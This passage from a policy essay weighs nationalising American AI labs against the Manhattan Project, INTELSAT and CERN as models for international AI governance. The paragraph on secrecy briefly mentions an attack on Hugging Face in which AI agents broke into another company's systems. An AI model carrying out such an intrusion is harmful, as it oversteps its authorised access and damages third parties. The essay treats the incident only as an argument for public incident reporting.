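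A better argument for merging the companies is that a single project could pool their chips and unpublished results. It might then pull further ahead of China, giving the United States more time to slow down later. This would depend on staff being willing to work for the government. The Manhattan Project recruited scientists who feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, whereas an AI researcher who dislikes working for the government can resign and move to London. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise AI, because the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment are private.

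AI would also remain a general-purpose technology after a government takeover. The government could stop training new models, but hospitals, banks and programmers would expect the existing ones to keep running and to improve. In 1946, by contrast, no business depended on plutonium. A government that owned ChatGPT would have several hundred million users, many of them voters, and some would want a new version as soon as China had a better model.

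### Could it keep secrets?

A state project could demand security clearances and prosecute leakers. It could also stop selling access to its models, which would end distillation, the practice of rivals training their own models on the answers. But OpenAI's costs run at about $84 billion a year, and customers pay for nearly half of that. Costs would fall without customers to serve, but taxpayers would have to cover what remained. If the government kept selling access to cover its costs, distillation could continue.

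Security clearances don't keep out every spy, as Klaus Fuchs had one when he passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz summarises, argues that key ideas would leak even under security as strict as that of Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. He therefore warns against plans to postpone safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because a small lead would leave little time for it.

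Secrecy also hampers debate and damages trust, as it did under Groves. For AI, losing public knowledge of incidents would be particularly serious. The public learned a good deal about the July attack on Hugging Face because the victim was a separate company and METR published a report. If the agents had belonged to a classified programme and broken into another government computer, officials could have kept the attack secret from both Congress and China. An incident channel would be of little use if the office responsible for sending the warning had classified the incident.

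### Could it sign?

A government takeover would help most by making it easier to limit AI development. If the government owned the laboratories, the president could limit a training run without persuading Congress to regulate anyone, and no company could sue to stop it. A foreign government might reasonably prefer a promise from the laboratories' owner to one from a regulator who faces years of litigation.

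A government takeover would make it harder for foreign governments to check American compliance with an agreement. In 1967, President Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to international inspectors, except those with direct national security significance. Most frontier AI laboratories today resemble the plants he offered to open. If the Pentagon or the Energy Department owned them, officials would have a strong case for excluding them from inspection on national security grounds.

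State ownership can also make cheating easier. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and within two years it had set up Biopreparat, which appeared to make medicines and vaccines but also developed germ weapons. The state owned the laboratories and employed everyone in them. Biopreparat had no shareholders to inform, and there was no independent press to investigate it. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. An American project would be harder to hide because American newspapers and courts are much freer, but a Chinese negotiator would remember the Pentagon's and the CIA's work with germs before 2001.

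Rivals may read a state project as a weapons programme even if its managers mean to build something else. The 2024 recommendation encourages that reading because it uses the language of racing and would have the defence secretary set priorities. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues under which states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage AI infrastructure. A single national project would be the natural target. China may already suspect American AI companies of working for the state, but it can see that they sell subscriptions and that one of them, Anthropic, has taken the Pentagon to court.

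A government also doesn't need to own AI companies to sign a treaty that covers them. The Outer Space Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both cover private companies, which governments license or inspect. A licensing law could give a president much of the control that a treaty requires, and the companies would be easier to inspect than after a takeover. In October 2026, Anthropic was promoting a draft bill that would let regulators block the release of some models. Ackerman objects that its thresholds, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, amount to letting AI kill up to 50 people. Setting a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make all smaller harms acceptable, but he is right to ask why regulators should have to wait for a danger that large. For a treaty, the bill's greater weakness is that blocking a model's release is too late,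 because the company could already have trained the model, used it internally and had its weights stolen.

### Who controls the owner

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She says analysts have examined three parts of the comparison too little: the Manhattan Project framing, command and control, and the difference between nuclear and AI safety. In her view, the government needs "space and time" to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. A wartime crash programme is a poor model for getting either. Groves was trying to reach one objective before the enemy did, and he left others to decide what should happen afterwards.

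Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, a power that most Americans dislike and some members of Congress have tried to restrict. The heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, when others misuse a released model. She worries about giving single individuals so much responsibility. Nationalisation would not solve this, because it would move the decisions from four or five competing executives to the president, who already has sole authority over nuclear strikes.

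The historian Adam Tooze (2026) makes a broader objection in *Against historic normalization*: comparing AI to the nuclear arms race comforts people. The arms race was managed and the West won the Cold War, so anyone who makes the comparison implicitly assumes a tolerable ending. In the Chinese version of his argument, in Caixin, he adds that AI is unprecedented because a technology with such geopolitical consequences came from the private sector, out of the search engine and advertising business.

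*Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that a government can take control of a company that is becoming too powerful, but no domestic institution can easily do the same to a government. It suggests that other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips, and might even demand copies of the model weights. Restraining a project in these ways would be dangerous. The essay argues that such threats are less likely against a consortium of governments, which would be stronger and have fewer enemies.

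### A company in an international satellite system

INTELSAT, which built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, is the best example of a consortium for a commercial technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history and recommends it as a model.

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T, which carried nearly all international calls from the United States, was planning its own satellite system. Its medium-altitude satellites would have needed ground stations that few poor countries could afford. The Kennedy administration wanted a victory in the space race and an audience in Africa and Asia, and it did not want AT&T to conduct foreign policy. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, as a private company. Telephone and telegraph companies, including AT&T, got half the shares, and the public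 could buy the rest. Each group chose six of the fifteen directors, and the president appointed the other three. Demand for the public shares exceeded the supply.

Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up INTELSAT through two temporary agreements, one signed by governments and the other by the bodies that would run the business. COMSAT signed the second for the United States, and state telephone services signed it for most other members. Members contributed capital and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

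Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. A limit on newcomers' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. But some decisions, such as passing a budget, also required the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If Europe withheld its agreement for 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and the other three could pass the budget with the United States. In practice, the members settled most questions unanimously.

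The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival system, and because the United States promised to renegotiate later, when both sides expected Europe to be stronger. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT handed over management by 1979. INTELSAT also became more willing to tolerate regional satellite systems. Cables and other satellites gradually took its business, and the members privatised it in 2001.

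### What would carry over to AI

INTELSAT shows that a shareholder-owned company can represent its country in an international organisation if governments make a treaty around it. A government could in principle make the same arrangement for an AI company without nationalising it. INTELSAT's temporary agreements are also worth copying, because governments reached them only two years after the founding of COMSAT and they let the leading country trade some of its later influence for an early start. The United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs chips from TSMC and machines from ASML. Those allies could therefore insist on a larger share of the votes.

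Congress could design COMSAT from scratch because it started with no customers. OpenAI and Anthropic already have customers, and their shareholders would want a good price for giving up control. The American lead in AI is also a few months, compared with several years in communications satellites. Allies that can download a good Chinese model have less reason to accept a minority vote than the Europeans had in 1964.

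The US government controlled the rockets as well. In the early 1970s France and West Germany wanted an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellites, and the United States agreed only on condition that the satellites not compete commercially with INTELSAT. The restriction worked for Symphonie, but it also helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, and American controls on them have similarly encouraged China to make its own.

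The greatest difference is in purpose. INTELSAT sold telephone and television links. It did not need the Soviet Union, which ran a much smaller system, Intersputnik, from 1971, and it could ignore the American armed forces, which built their own satellites. A consortium meant to limit dangerous AI could not ignore China or the Pentagon. Its limits would have little effect if China stayed outside or the Pentagon trained its own frontier models. If China did join, it would be very unlikely to accept an American majority, for the same reason that the Soviet Union distrusted the Atomic Development Authority.

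Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* addresses part of this problem by proposing a consortium with a monopoly on developing AGI. The founding members would be democracies, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. Members would forbid frontier training outside the project and divide control of the weights, partly to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. This is a serious answer to the danger of concentrated power, but members would still need a way to stop other countries from developing AGI and to share the technology among themselves without losing control of it. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that keeping the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project would be hard, if not impossible, and that this might be enough to rule the idea out. Forethought leaves open whether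 an international project is desirable.

### A CERN for AI

Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded near Geneva in 1954. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. In 2023 Ho and colleagues suggested that countries might cooperate on AI safety research in a similar way. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a €20 billion plan for AI data centres to CERN.

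The usual objection to using CERN as a model is that it makes no commercial product. Its discoveries help no member sell more than another, and in 1993 it gave away the software behind the World Wide Web. Forethought expects AGI to be mainly a commercial technology, for which a scientific laboratory is a poor model. The scale of spending also differs, as OpenAI spent more than ten times CERN's annual budget in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A laboratory that published its frontier models, as CERN publishes its results, would also make them available to everyone the controls were meant to restrain.

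A joint laboratory that worked only on safety would avoid most of this. Countries usually want their rivals to have better ways of testing models and preventing accidents. American and Russian nuclear scientists cooperated in a similar way in the 1990s to protect bomb material from theft. The laboratory could develop the inspection instruments that a treaty would need, and both sides could examine them before relying on them. But its researchers would need to study the newest models, so the owners of those models would have to give them access.
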